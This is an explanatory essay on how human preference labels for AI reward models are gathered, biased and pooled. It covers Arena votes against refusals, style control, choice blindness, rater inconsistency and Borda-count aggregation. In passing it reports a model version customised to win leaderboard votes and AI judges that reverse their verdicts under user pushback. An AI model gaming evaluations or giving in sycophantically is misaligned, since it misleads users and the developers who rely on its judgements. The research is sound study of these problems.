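The seven datasets were Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, votes on Reddit comments, a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF and the training mixture for a model called Tulu 3. Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting consistently did well. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset:

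| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Arena | Refuses the request | -31 points |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | -14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | -14 points |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
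| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | -14 points |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |

Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, which was what PRISM's raters disliked most. The groups answered different questions about different topics, so the reversals don't show that they would disagree about the same pairs. For example, a PRISM rater who dislikes jokes in a conversation about abortion may enjoy them in one about football.

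### Why Arena's voters punish refusals

The largest effect in the Arena data was that voters tended to reject refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest values and found that one response had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often supplied unsafe content and won. Voters also tended to reject answers that avoided sexual content, even after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

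HH-RLHF shows the opposite pattern, but much of that may come from the instruction to pick the more harmful response. Arena's visitors get no such instruction and judge answers to their own requests. A visitor whose request is refused has an obvious motive to vote for the other answer. The vote doesn't show whether they wanted the content, thought the refusal unnecessary, or were testing which model would comply.

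The researchers then swapped the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained reward models on the result. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the model trained on the original votes was right 8.9% of the time, and the model trained after 1,000 swaps was right 46.2% of the time. Guessing would score 25%. Scores in other areas, including maths and following instructions, stayed about the same. The same kind of relabelling moved 16 of 30 models on the Arena leaderboard by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

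This is good evidence that the feature affects what a reward model learns, whatever the voters' reasons were. It also replaces the voters' preference with the developer's. That is reasonable if voters are there to apply the developer's standards, but much harder to justify if their choices are supposed to carry authority.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards have a narrower problem. Their operators want to know which model would win if the answers looked more alike, so they choose a few style features in advance and add them to the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this for Chatbot Arena, which the group ran at the time. In the adjusted version, the log-odds that A beats B are

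(strength of A's model - strength of B's model) + g × (difference in style)

where g is the estimated effect of style. The features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each difference is relative to the two answers' combined total. An answer of 40 tokens is therefore much longer than one of 20, while 520 tokens against 500 hardly counts.

Length swayed raters most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation would give a model a 56% chance of beating an equally strong one. After adjustment for these effects, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th on the leaderboard and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

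In 2025 Arena added emojis and emotional tone to the features its rankings can adjust for, using a Gemini model to classify the tone of each answer. With this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta had customised that version of Maverick "to optimize for human preference".

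Neutral answers lost to very positive ones 64% of the time and to very negative ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the winning negative answers were replies to requests such as "Roast me". If so, voters used different criteria for different requests, and a single coefficient for tone would average the different preferences.

A rival leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also uses style control, and Arena now shows the adjusted ranking by default for text, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. But the adjustment can also remove credit for substance. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make its answers both longer and more likely to be right. Controlling for length would then remove some of the model's credit for being correct.

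### How a confident tone hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) changed the tone of answers on purpose, which came closer to testing how raters would have judged the same answer in another tone. Comparing answers that happen to differ in tone can't show this.

The study first measured how much various errors affect people's overall judgement. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten kinds of error. Other crowdworkers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusing to answer lowered scores the most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered them much less.

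That could mean people didn't much mind false statements, or that they often failed to notice them. The next experiment supports the second explanation. The researchers gave models a hidden instruction to answer either assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers.

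Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left fewer claims to get wrong.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers acted as their own experts and accept that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction, although the main comparison excludes them. The crowdworkers gave scores and marked errors rather than making forced choices.

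Asking about each quality separately did not fully solve the problem either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a poor impression of the response and let it affect their other answers.

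### Why a predictive feature may be nobody's reason

A rater who wants accuracy may pick an answer for its assertive tone because she takes confidence as a sign of knowledge. If someone pointed out an error in that answer, she would probably change her mind.

A feature can also predict choices without affecting them. Suppose raters always pick the more accurate response, and the more accurate response is the longer one in 80% of pairs. The longer response will win 80% of the time. A regression whose only predictor is which response is longer would give length a coefficient of ln 4, or about 1.39, even though no rater considered length.

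Adding accuracy to the regression would correct this, but only if someone had measured it. When LMSYS added length to a regression that had covered only formatting, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore associated with length, and some of the apparent preference for length may be associated with a quality that nobody measured.

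Movva and colleagues state that their features may not cause people's choices. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Accuracy, one of the most obvious reasons for preferring a response, therefore had little chance of appearing among the features.

A language model compared the features with the reasons raters had written for 5,000 choices in Community Alignment. It judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, while 33% matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random. The features evidently have some connection with the reasons people give, though some of the matches could be due to chance.

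Another approach is to have a language model guess the reason for each vote. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, showed GPT-4o 18,319 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, with the winner of each, and asked what could explain the choice. It produced 4,469 different phrases, which the researchers grouped and reduced to 21 categories. The guessed reasons included clarity for 48% of the votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%. The mix varied by topic, with humour rare for computer science but common for the arts.

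The researchers say that the 21 categories capture over 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. But that figure is the share of GPT-4o's phrases that fell into those categories, so it describes GPT-4o's guesses rather than people's preferences. To check the guesses, the researchers asked 50 people why somebody else had preferred the winning response, and they accepted GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time.

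That shows the explanations are plausible to outsiders, but none of the original voters confirmed them. An outsider who knows which response won can usually find something good to say about it. Reversing some of the winners would test whether GPT-4o's explanations sound just as convincing for the response that lost.

### Two populations with the same choice share

In one hypothetical population, everyone wants the more accurate response. Response A is more accurate, and 70% pick it, but 30% misjudge the pair and pick B. In a second population, B is the accurate response, but 70% pick A because they like its tone, while 30% pick B because it is accurate.

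A's choice share is 70% in both. The estimated score difference is ln(7/3), or 0.85, in both, and two raters drawn at random agree 58% of the time in both. Yet training a model to write more like A would make it more accurate in the population that wants accuracy and less accurate in the one that mostly goes by tone. Collecting more choices of the same kind would only measure the 70% more precisely. Other kinds of data could separate the two:

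| Extra data | Everyone wants accuracy | 70% go by tone |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fact-checks both responses | A is accurate | B is accurate |
| Raters learn which response contains the error | A's share rises to 100% | A's share stays at 70% |
| The same raters judge the pair again | They repeat their choice 58% of the time, if mistakes are random | They always repeat their choice |
| Each rater judges ten pairs that set accuracy against tone | Nearly everyone picks the accurate response 4 to 10 times | 30% always pick it and 70% never do |
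| An editor gives both responses the same tone | A keeps its 70% | A falls to 35%, if those who went by tone now split evenly |

The fact-check settles this example only because a different response is accurate in each population. If A were both accurate and pleasant, we couldn't tell from the fact-check why people chose it. Asking the same question twice exposes random slips but not false beliefs, since someone who believes a myth will choose the response repeating it each time they are asked. Pointing out the error to raters deals with false beliefs, but it may also make them feel obliged to count an error they would otherwise have ignored.

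Editing the responses comes closest to a controlled experiment, if the editor changes only one thing. Wu and Aji took a similar approach in *Style Over Substance*, building a dataset of answers with deliberate flaws and having crowdworkers, experts and language models compare them. Asking raters for their reasons would be simpler, but it works only if they know what those reasons are.

Researchers need little more than an anonymous identifier to follow each rater across many pairs. Movva and colleagues used the identifiers in Community Alignment to estimate how much each feature's effect varied between raters. Overall, raters preferred lists to paragraphs by a wide margin, but they differed more on this than on any other feature, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Without identifiers, the researchers would have found the same overall margin but could not have detected that minority.

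A rater's age, gender or country alone would be a poor guide to their judgements. Xu and Jurgens report that these attributes help explain judgements on some subjects, such as hate speech, but not consistently on less socially charged ones. Even where groups differ on average, a group's average doesn't reliably predict an individual member's choice.

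## Do raters hold a settled preference, and do they know why they chose?

One rater's choices across many pairs reveal her preferences only if she already has some. If she has no view on a pair, or forms one while reading it, her label still looks like any other. Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did, since they also rely on people's answers, and people will usually answer a question whether or not they have thought about it.

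### Answers from people with no opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions over four years, in interviews usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random.

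People might simply have changed their minds. But if 35% of them switched sides between one interview and the next, only about 55% would be on the same side in the first interview and the third. Converse found that the first interview predicted the third about as well as the second interview did. He explained this by supposing that some people had a firm view and the rest answered at random. To get 13 matches in 20, 30% would need a firm view:

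0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65

A random answer of this kind is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter.

This account fitted almost perfectly on the question where Converse most expected it to, which was whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. It fitted somewhat less well on other questions, where he thought a small group really was changing its mind.

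Converse found that people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it than other people did to the same question. This is evidence against blaming badly written questions, which would make everyone's answers unsteady.

Non-attitudes are hard to spot in any one person, because someone who guesses will give the same answer in three interviews one time in four. In the 30-70 mixture, more than a third of the people who never changed sides would be guessers whose answers happened to match.

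### Preferences formed while answering

In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no complete existing ranking of the options and build a preference while answering, from whatever the task makes salient. A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude because the person is responding to something she cares about in the options. The reversals between choosing and pricing bets, described earlier, are part of the evidence. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

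The political scientist John Zaller similarly argued that people hold many considerations about a topic and answer survey questions from the ones that come to mind. Suppose a rater of the career prompt could think of three points in favour of A, the short list, and one in favour of B, the warmer answer. If each point is equally likely to come to mind first, and she goes by the one that does, she will pick A 75% of the time. If she has just read a message from someone in distress, warmth may come to mind sooner and she may pick B. Either choice reflects something she values, but she has no fixed ranking of A and B for the label to record.

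### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labels record preferences at all before deciding how to pool them. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other. They are concerned about judgements of harm, political balance and other contested values, which training increasingly relies on.

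They looked for unsteady answers in two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people scored responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges with the same model scores that differed by at least 15 points. They sorted these cases into four types and think each needs a different remedy.

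| Type | Cases | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the task and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
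| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Use the answer in training |

These cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and did not classify the exchanges that people scored consistently. The classification also depends on the coder's judgement, since a case counted as a non-attitude largely because the coder could not imagine anyone having a preference about it. That rule largely explains why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like ended up in that category. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

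PRISM's design allows other explanations too. At the start of a conversation, people saw up to four responses together, so a plain greeting might have scored 100 beside three worse responses and 10 beside three better ones. In later turns, both responses came from the same model. If the model wrote the same text twice, a person could have given the two copies different scores side by side, which would not be a change of mind over time. Kirk and colleagues also say that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

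A rater's scores can also change without changing her choice. If she gives two responses 87 and 50 one day, and 54 and 20 another day, she would pick the same response both times. If she scores them 60 and 58, their order could easily reverse the next time. Neither dataset used forced choices, so they give only indirect evidence about the labels that most reward models learn from.

### How often scores change, and with which wording

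Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each person gave to similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Both counts probably include reasonable differences. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses. PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, so the researchers used seven pairs of similar ones, and they thought people should score four of those pairs differently. Judging from their breakdown, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt the researchers also considered more harmful in roughly 100 of the 240 cases.

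The other three pairs are a cleaner test because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be the same request in different words.

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
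| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The app and reactor requests produced about the same number of large shifts. For the app, the shifts went in both directions and nearly cancelled out when pooled. For the reactor, one person scored the two prompts 100 and 0, and the second wording scored 15 points lower on average. Adding more raters would not remove that 15-point difference.

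This looks like a constructed preference, with the wording determining what came to mind. Some raters may also have seen a real difference, since the first prompt mentions "ignoring alarms" while the second asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like an engineer's goal. With only three pairs, a debatable judgement about one matters a great deal.

### What happens when the inconsistent raters are removed

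Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This claim relies on a different measure, which compares each rater's scores for different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

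A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as between unrelated prompts. The rater may be guessing, or may see real differences in harm within the theme, for example giving one privacy prompt 10 and a far worse one 90. Such differences are likely in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues generated its prompts at every level from harmless to plainly harmful. Most raters' average ratios were below 1, so their scores followed the themes to some extent.

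The researchers split the raters at the median ratio and simulated panels of five. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The more consistent half scored prompts 13.19 points higher on average, so removing the less consistent half also removed the more lenient raters.

Suppose the consistent half of raters gives a borderline prompt an average of 55 and the inconsistent half gives it 42. The overall average is 48.5, just below the line, and removing the inconsistent half raises it to 55. Removing equally lenient raters who never contradicted themselves would have the same effect. Researchers would have to adjust for each rater's general severity to isolate the effect of inconsistency. Differences in severity may also reflect real differences in values. Li and colleagues found that raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm scores,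 although together, the personal traits they tested explained only about 2% of the variation.

The published numbers also need careful reading. According to the abstract, filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.19 is the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points. In an appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the consistent half voted, and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Of the 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3% and the two counts together are 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them.

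The simulation shows that labels for borderline prompts depend on who sits on a small panel. The people removed may still have had preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Explaining a choice that one did not make

A rater with a steady preference may still not know what produced it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

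In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often confidently explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with AI responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. For about half of the pairs, a new page then showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

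One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one about the planet Venus and the devil. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised this response as "specific and accurate".

People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by Wu's measure. Language models sorted the reasons people gave, with no information about which swaps had been detected, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

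| What the participant wrote after a swap | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that matched the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that matched the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Something too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% counts people who did not object, some of whom may have noticed the swap. The page asked for a reason but did not ask whether the response shown was the right one, so a participant who suspected a software fault or a slip of the mouse might have carried on. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had not objected to any of their four swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also hid the other response, so people had to rely on memory.

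Only 21% of the reasons clearly came from the swapped response. More than a third still described the original one, which suggests that many people had chosen it for a reason and partly remembered it.

Every participant chose before the swap took place. In an ordinary task, that choice would already have been recorded as the preference label, and nothing that happened afterward could show that it was wrong. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the rationale, the reason a rater gives for a choice, than on the label. If people can justify a response they rejected, a fluent justification of the one they picked is weak evidence of why they picked it.

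Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But those labels came from different people, who may have had different tastes or followed different instructions. Showing the same people the same pairs again would have tested whether their choices were stable, and Wu lists this as future work. It would also be worth testing whether asking for reasons changes later labels, because Johansson's team found that swapping people's choices between faces carried over into their later choices.

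### Do AI judges remember what they chose?

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each compared 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The next message calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

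Unlike the human participants, the models could reread both responses and their own earlier answer. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had answered with only a letter and no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting false attributions rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but the increase was significant for only four of the 15 models, and six caught nearly every false attribution with or without written reasons. Many of the models evidently did not need their written reasons to identify their choice.

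Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models because a coding error spoiled the test for two others. Switching under this pressure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. An AI judge that gives one verdict per pair without further discussion would not face this pressure, but it matters when a developer discusses the verdict with the judge or reveals which answer is expected.

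### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF after swapping the winner and loser in some of the labels. The accuracy figures in the table are Wu's for the smaller model. The last two columns apply the Bradley-Terry formula to a pair on which 75% of raters pick A.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | A's choice share would become | Estimated score difference |
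|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 65% | 0.62 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 50% | 0 |

Accuracy here is how often the model scores the winner higher in a set of labels that were not swapped. Random swaps shrink the score gap between A and B long before they change the order, so accuracy should fall slowly at first. In Wu's experiment, the smaller model's average gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's when about 33% were. For the 75% pair, the formula gives a halving at 23%.

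Wu is therefore right to warn that a developer who watches only accuracy could miss the damage. When the reward models were used to pick the best of up to 64 responses, they gave less benefit as more labels were swapped, and none at 50%. Even at 50%, the scores of the selected responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The model trained on the original labels served as the standard of quality, so this test did not involve people's judgements. Swapping the 30% of labels with the narrowest score gaps did far more harm than swapping the 30% with the widest, and Wu suspects that raters' preferences are least stable on the close pairs.

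But the human experiment did not find any wrong labels, so its 91% cannot be looked up as a rate in this table. The number of real labels that are effectively random remains unknown.

### Telling a weak preference from none

A rater who chooses differently on different occasions isn't necessarily making errors. Economists' random-utility models assume that a person's valuation of each option fluctuates between occasions, and the Bradley-Terry model can be read the same way. On this reading, a rater who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which a score difference of 1.10 describes correctly. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right reading of a constructed preference. But they object that the same formula would also fit people who have no preference, or who choose based on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses.

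Repeating a pair can help to tell these cases apart. Here are three groups of 100 raters who would all give A a choice share of 75%:

| Raters | Same choice when they see the pair again |
|---|---|
| All 100 lean towards A and pick it 75% of the time | 62.5% |
| 50 always pick A and 50 guess | 75% |
| 75 always pick A and 25 always pick B | 100% |

Having each of the 100 raters repeat one comparison would usually be enough to tell these groups apart, provided that they had forgotten their first answers. Classifying an individual is much harder. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. Over 20 repeated pairs, a rater with a 75% chance of choosing her preferred option each time would match her earlier choice 12 or 13 times on average, and a rater who guessed would match ten times. About one guesser in eight would reach 13 matches by luck, while about half of the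 raters with this weak preference would fall short of 13. The researchers also suggest treating any changed answer to a two-way choice as an inconsistency, which would count against a rater with this weak preference on more than a third of repeated pairs.

Converse's data raise a similar difficulty. His 13 matches in 20 would also occur if nobody guessed and each person leaned towards one side or the other, choosing it 77% of the time. When opinion is evenly divided between two sides, even three interviews cannot separate that population from one with 30% firm believers and 70% guessers. Ten interviews could, because about 30% of the mixed population would give the same answer every time, compared with 8% of the population with weak leanings. It is therefore important to his case that people who had brought up a topic themselves gave steadier answers, which shows that people were not all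 equally unsure.

Repeating an identical comparison won't reveal that a rater lacks a preference if the rater chooses by habit. Someone who always picks the response on the left will repeat every choice until the developer swaps the sides, and will then reverse every one. Swapping sides won't expose someone who always picks the longer response. Detecting that habit requires versions of equal length.

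Rewording the prompt is the better test for a constructed preference. Suppose A wins 75% of the time with one wording and 40% with another that means the same. The raters are responding to something real, but A's pooled share will depend on how often each wording appears in the dataset. If A wins 75% with both, a weak preference is more likely.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that none of these checks would detect raters who read "helpful" in different ways but apply their own reading consistently.

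## What happens to different reasons when choices are pooled into one score?

Two raters can each have a settled preference, know their own reasons and apply them consistently, and still disagree. The reward model has to give each response a single score, so fitting it amounts to holding a vote, and the voting rule determines whose preferences carry weight.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

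*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to cover who made the choice, which of several instructions the person was following, lapses of judgement and even the day of the week. It defines u(a, z) as the value of response a in hidden context z. The reward model receives only a, so its score has to summarise the values across every z.

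When choices are pooled, the single score provably follows the Borda count, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in eighteenth-century France. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the other candidates. If a developer samples pairs uniformly and collects unlimited choices, and the reward model can give each response any score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses in the order of their Borda counts.

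The proof is short. If the developer raises A's score slightly, each opponent C changes the loss at a rate equal to the fitted win rate minus the observed one. At the minimum these differences must cancel out, so

sum over C of σ(r(A) - r(C)) = sum over C of P(A chosen over C)

The right-hand side is the sum of A's observed win rates. If we also count each response as tying with itself, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. But the equation only makes the totals match, so the fitted rate for any single pair can be far from the observed one.

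In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation back to Zermelo's work on tournaments. Most early authors assumed that the results followed the Bradley-Terry formula, but the theorem holds even when they don't. The survey also covers candidate responses that appear with unequal frequency. If the developer draws both responses independently, the Borda count becomes a weighted average in which opponents that appear more often count for more.

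### When a few people care a lot

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer B by 1 unit of value and 20% prefer A by 10 units. On average, A is worth more:

0.2 × 10 - 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

If everyone picks the response they value more, B wins 80% of the choices and scores higher than A by ln 4, or 1.39.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would slightly prefer to read about something else. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which barely helps the majority and may stop poorer students from finding out how to pay for college.

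Siththaranjan and colleagues use two cases to prove that no method that learns only from pairwise choices can always rank responses by their average value. In the first, half of the raters value B 3 points more than A, and the other half value A 1 point more than B, so B is worth 1 point more on average. In the second, half value B 1 point more and half value A 3 points more, so A is worth 1 point more on average. The choices split evenly in both cases, so they don't show which response has the higher average value.

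Noisy choices can carry some of the missing information about how strong preferences are. Suppose that raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, and that 80% prefer B by 0.1 while 20% prefer A by 1. The larger group picks B only 52% of the time, while the smaller group picks A 73% of the time. A wins 53% of all choices because the smaller group's stronger preference makes its choices more consistent.

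A varied set of candidates can also help. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals the share of candidates that a rater likes less than it, averaged over raters. A preference for A over B therefore counts according to how many other candidates lie between them. If each rater's values for the candidates are spread evenly over 20 units, the 20% minority's gap of 10 units covers half of the candidates, and the 80% majority's gap of 1 unit covers a twentieth. A's average win rate is then 6 percentage points higher than B's (0.2 × 50 - 0.8 × 5), so A ranks above B, as it does by average value. Repeated samples from one model are unlikely to be that varied.

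### When a third response decides between two

The set of candidates can also change the result for the worse. Suppose that 51% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49. But every rater prefers B to C, which gives B an average win rate of 74.5%, against 51% for A and 24.5% for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first. If the developer had never shown C, the model would have ranked A first.

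The Bradley-Terry fit to these choices shows what has happened:

| Pair | Observed choice share | Fitted choice share |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over A | 49% | 67% |

B's two rates add up to 149% in both columns, as the theorem requires. The fit reaches that total by turning B's narrow loss to A into a comfortable win.

C can have this effect even when it is rare. Under the weighted version of the Borda count, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 2% of the sampled responses. Everyone ranks C directly below B, so C could be a copy of B with a clumsy last sentence. Language models often produce such near-copies, so Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours. To use it, the developer must decide which responses count as close.

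Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many of these votes they win. A would then come first, with two wins out of two, and the training data would no longer show that 49% of raters put A last.

### When the winner loses on every criterion

The raters in those examples might all have had the same kind of reason. Now suppose five raters compare A and B on accuracy, tone and safety, and each picks the response that is better on at least two of the three.

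| Rater | Accuracy | Tone | Safety | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | B, 3 to 2 | B, 3 to 2 | B, 3 to 2 | A, 3 to 2 |

A wins the choice, and the reward model scores it higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41. Yet most raters consider B more accurate, most consider it better in tone, and most consider it safer. Political scientists call this pattern Ostrogorski's paradox, after Moisey Ostrogorski, a critic of party politics who wanted people to vote on issues one at a time.

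A may still be the right choice. Voting on each criterion separately ignores how raters weigh the criteria against each other, and rater 1 may care enough about accuracy to justify her vote for A. But a developer would be mistaken to infer from A's win that raters found it more accurate, better in tone, or safer.

### When it pays to misreport a preference

Under a Borda count, voters sometimes gain by lying about what they prefer, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive. In the example with three responses, B wins even though 51% of raters like A best. If those raters all claim to prefer C to B, the average win rates become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, so A wins.

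The other 49%, who prefer B to C and C to A, can retaliate by claiming to prefer C to B. C's average then rises to 74.5% and it wins, even though every rater actually prefers B to C and the 51% like C least.

Changing the voting rule wouldn't entirely remove the incentive to misreport preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem states that with three or more possible winners, every rule that always picks a single winner either gives one voter all the power or sometimes rewards lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists this theorem among the limits on the design of voting rules, and strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

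How much this matters depends on who the raters are. In the example, more than 47% of raters have to lie before A overtakes B, and they need to know roughly how everyone else will choose. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to care which response wins and cannot see the totals. Organised users who want a chatbot to take their side on a political question have a motive to lie, and so does a company whose model is on a public leaderboard. Raters gain nothing by lying when there are only two responses and a plain vote between them.

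### How much value pooling can lose

The Pell Grant example shows that pooling can pick a response with a lower average value, but not how much lower. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss as distortion. Distortion is the highest average value any permitted choice could have achieved, divided by the average value of the method's choice. A distortion of 1 means that no permitted choice would have had a higher average value, and a method is rated by its worst-case distortion over all possible populations.

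They assume that every person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula,

P(A chosen over B) = σ(k × (u(A) - u(B)))

where k measures how sharply people choose. (They write it as β, but it is unrelated to the β that limits how far training can move a model.) They treat one prompt at a time and look at the limit of unlimited raters.

Even then, if each person makes only one choice, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

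(k/2) × (1 + exp(-k))/(1 - exp(-k))

The Borda count, and with it the standard reward model, is certain to stay below the square of that number.

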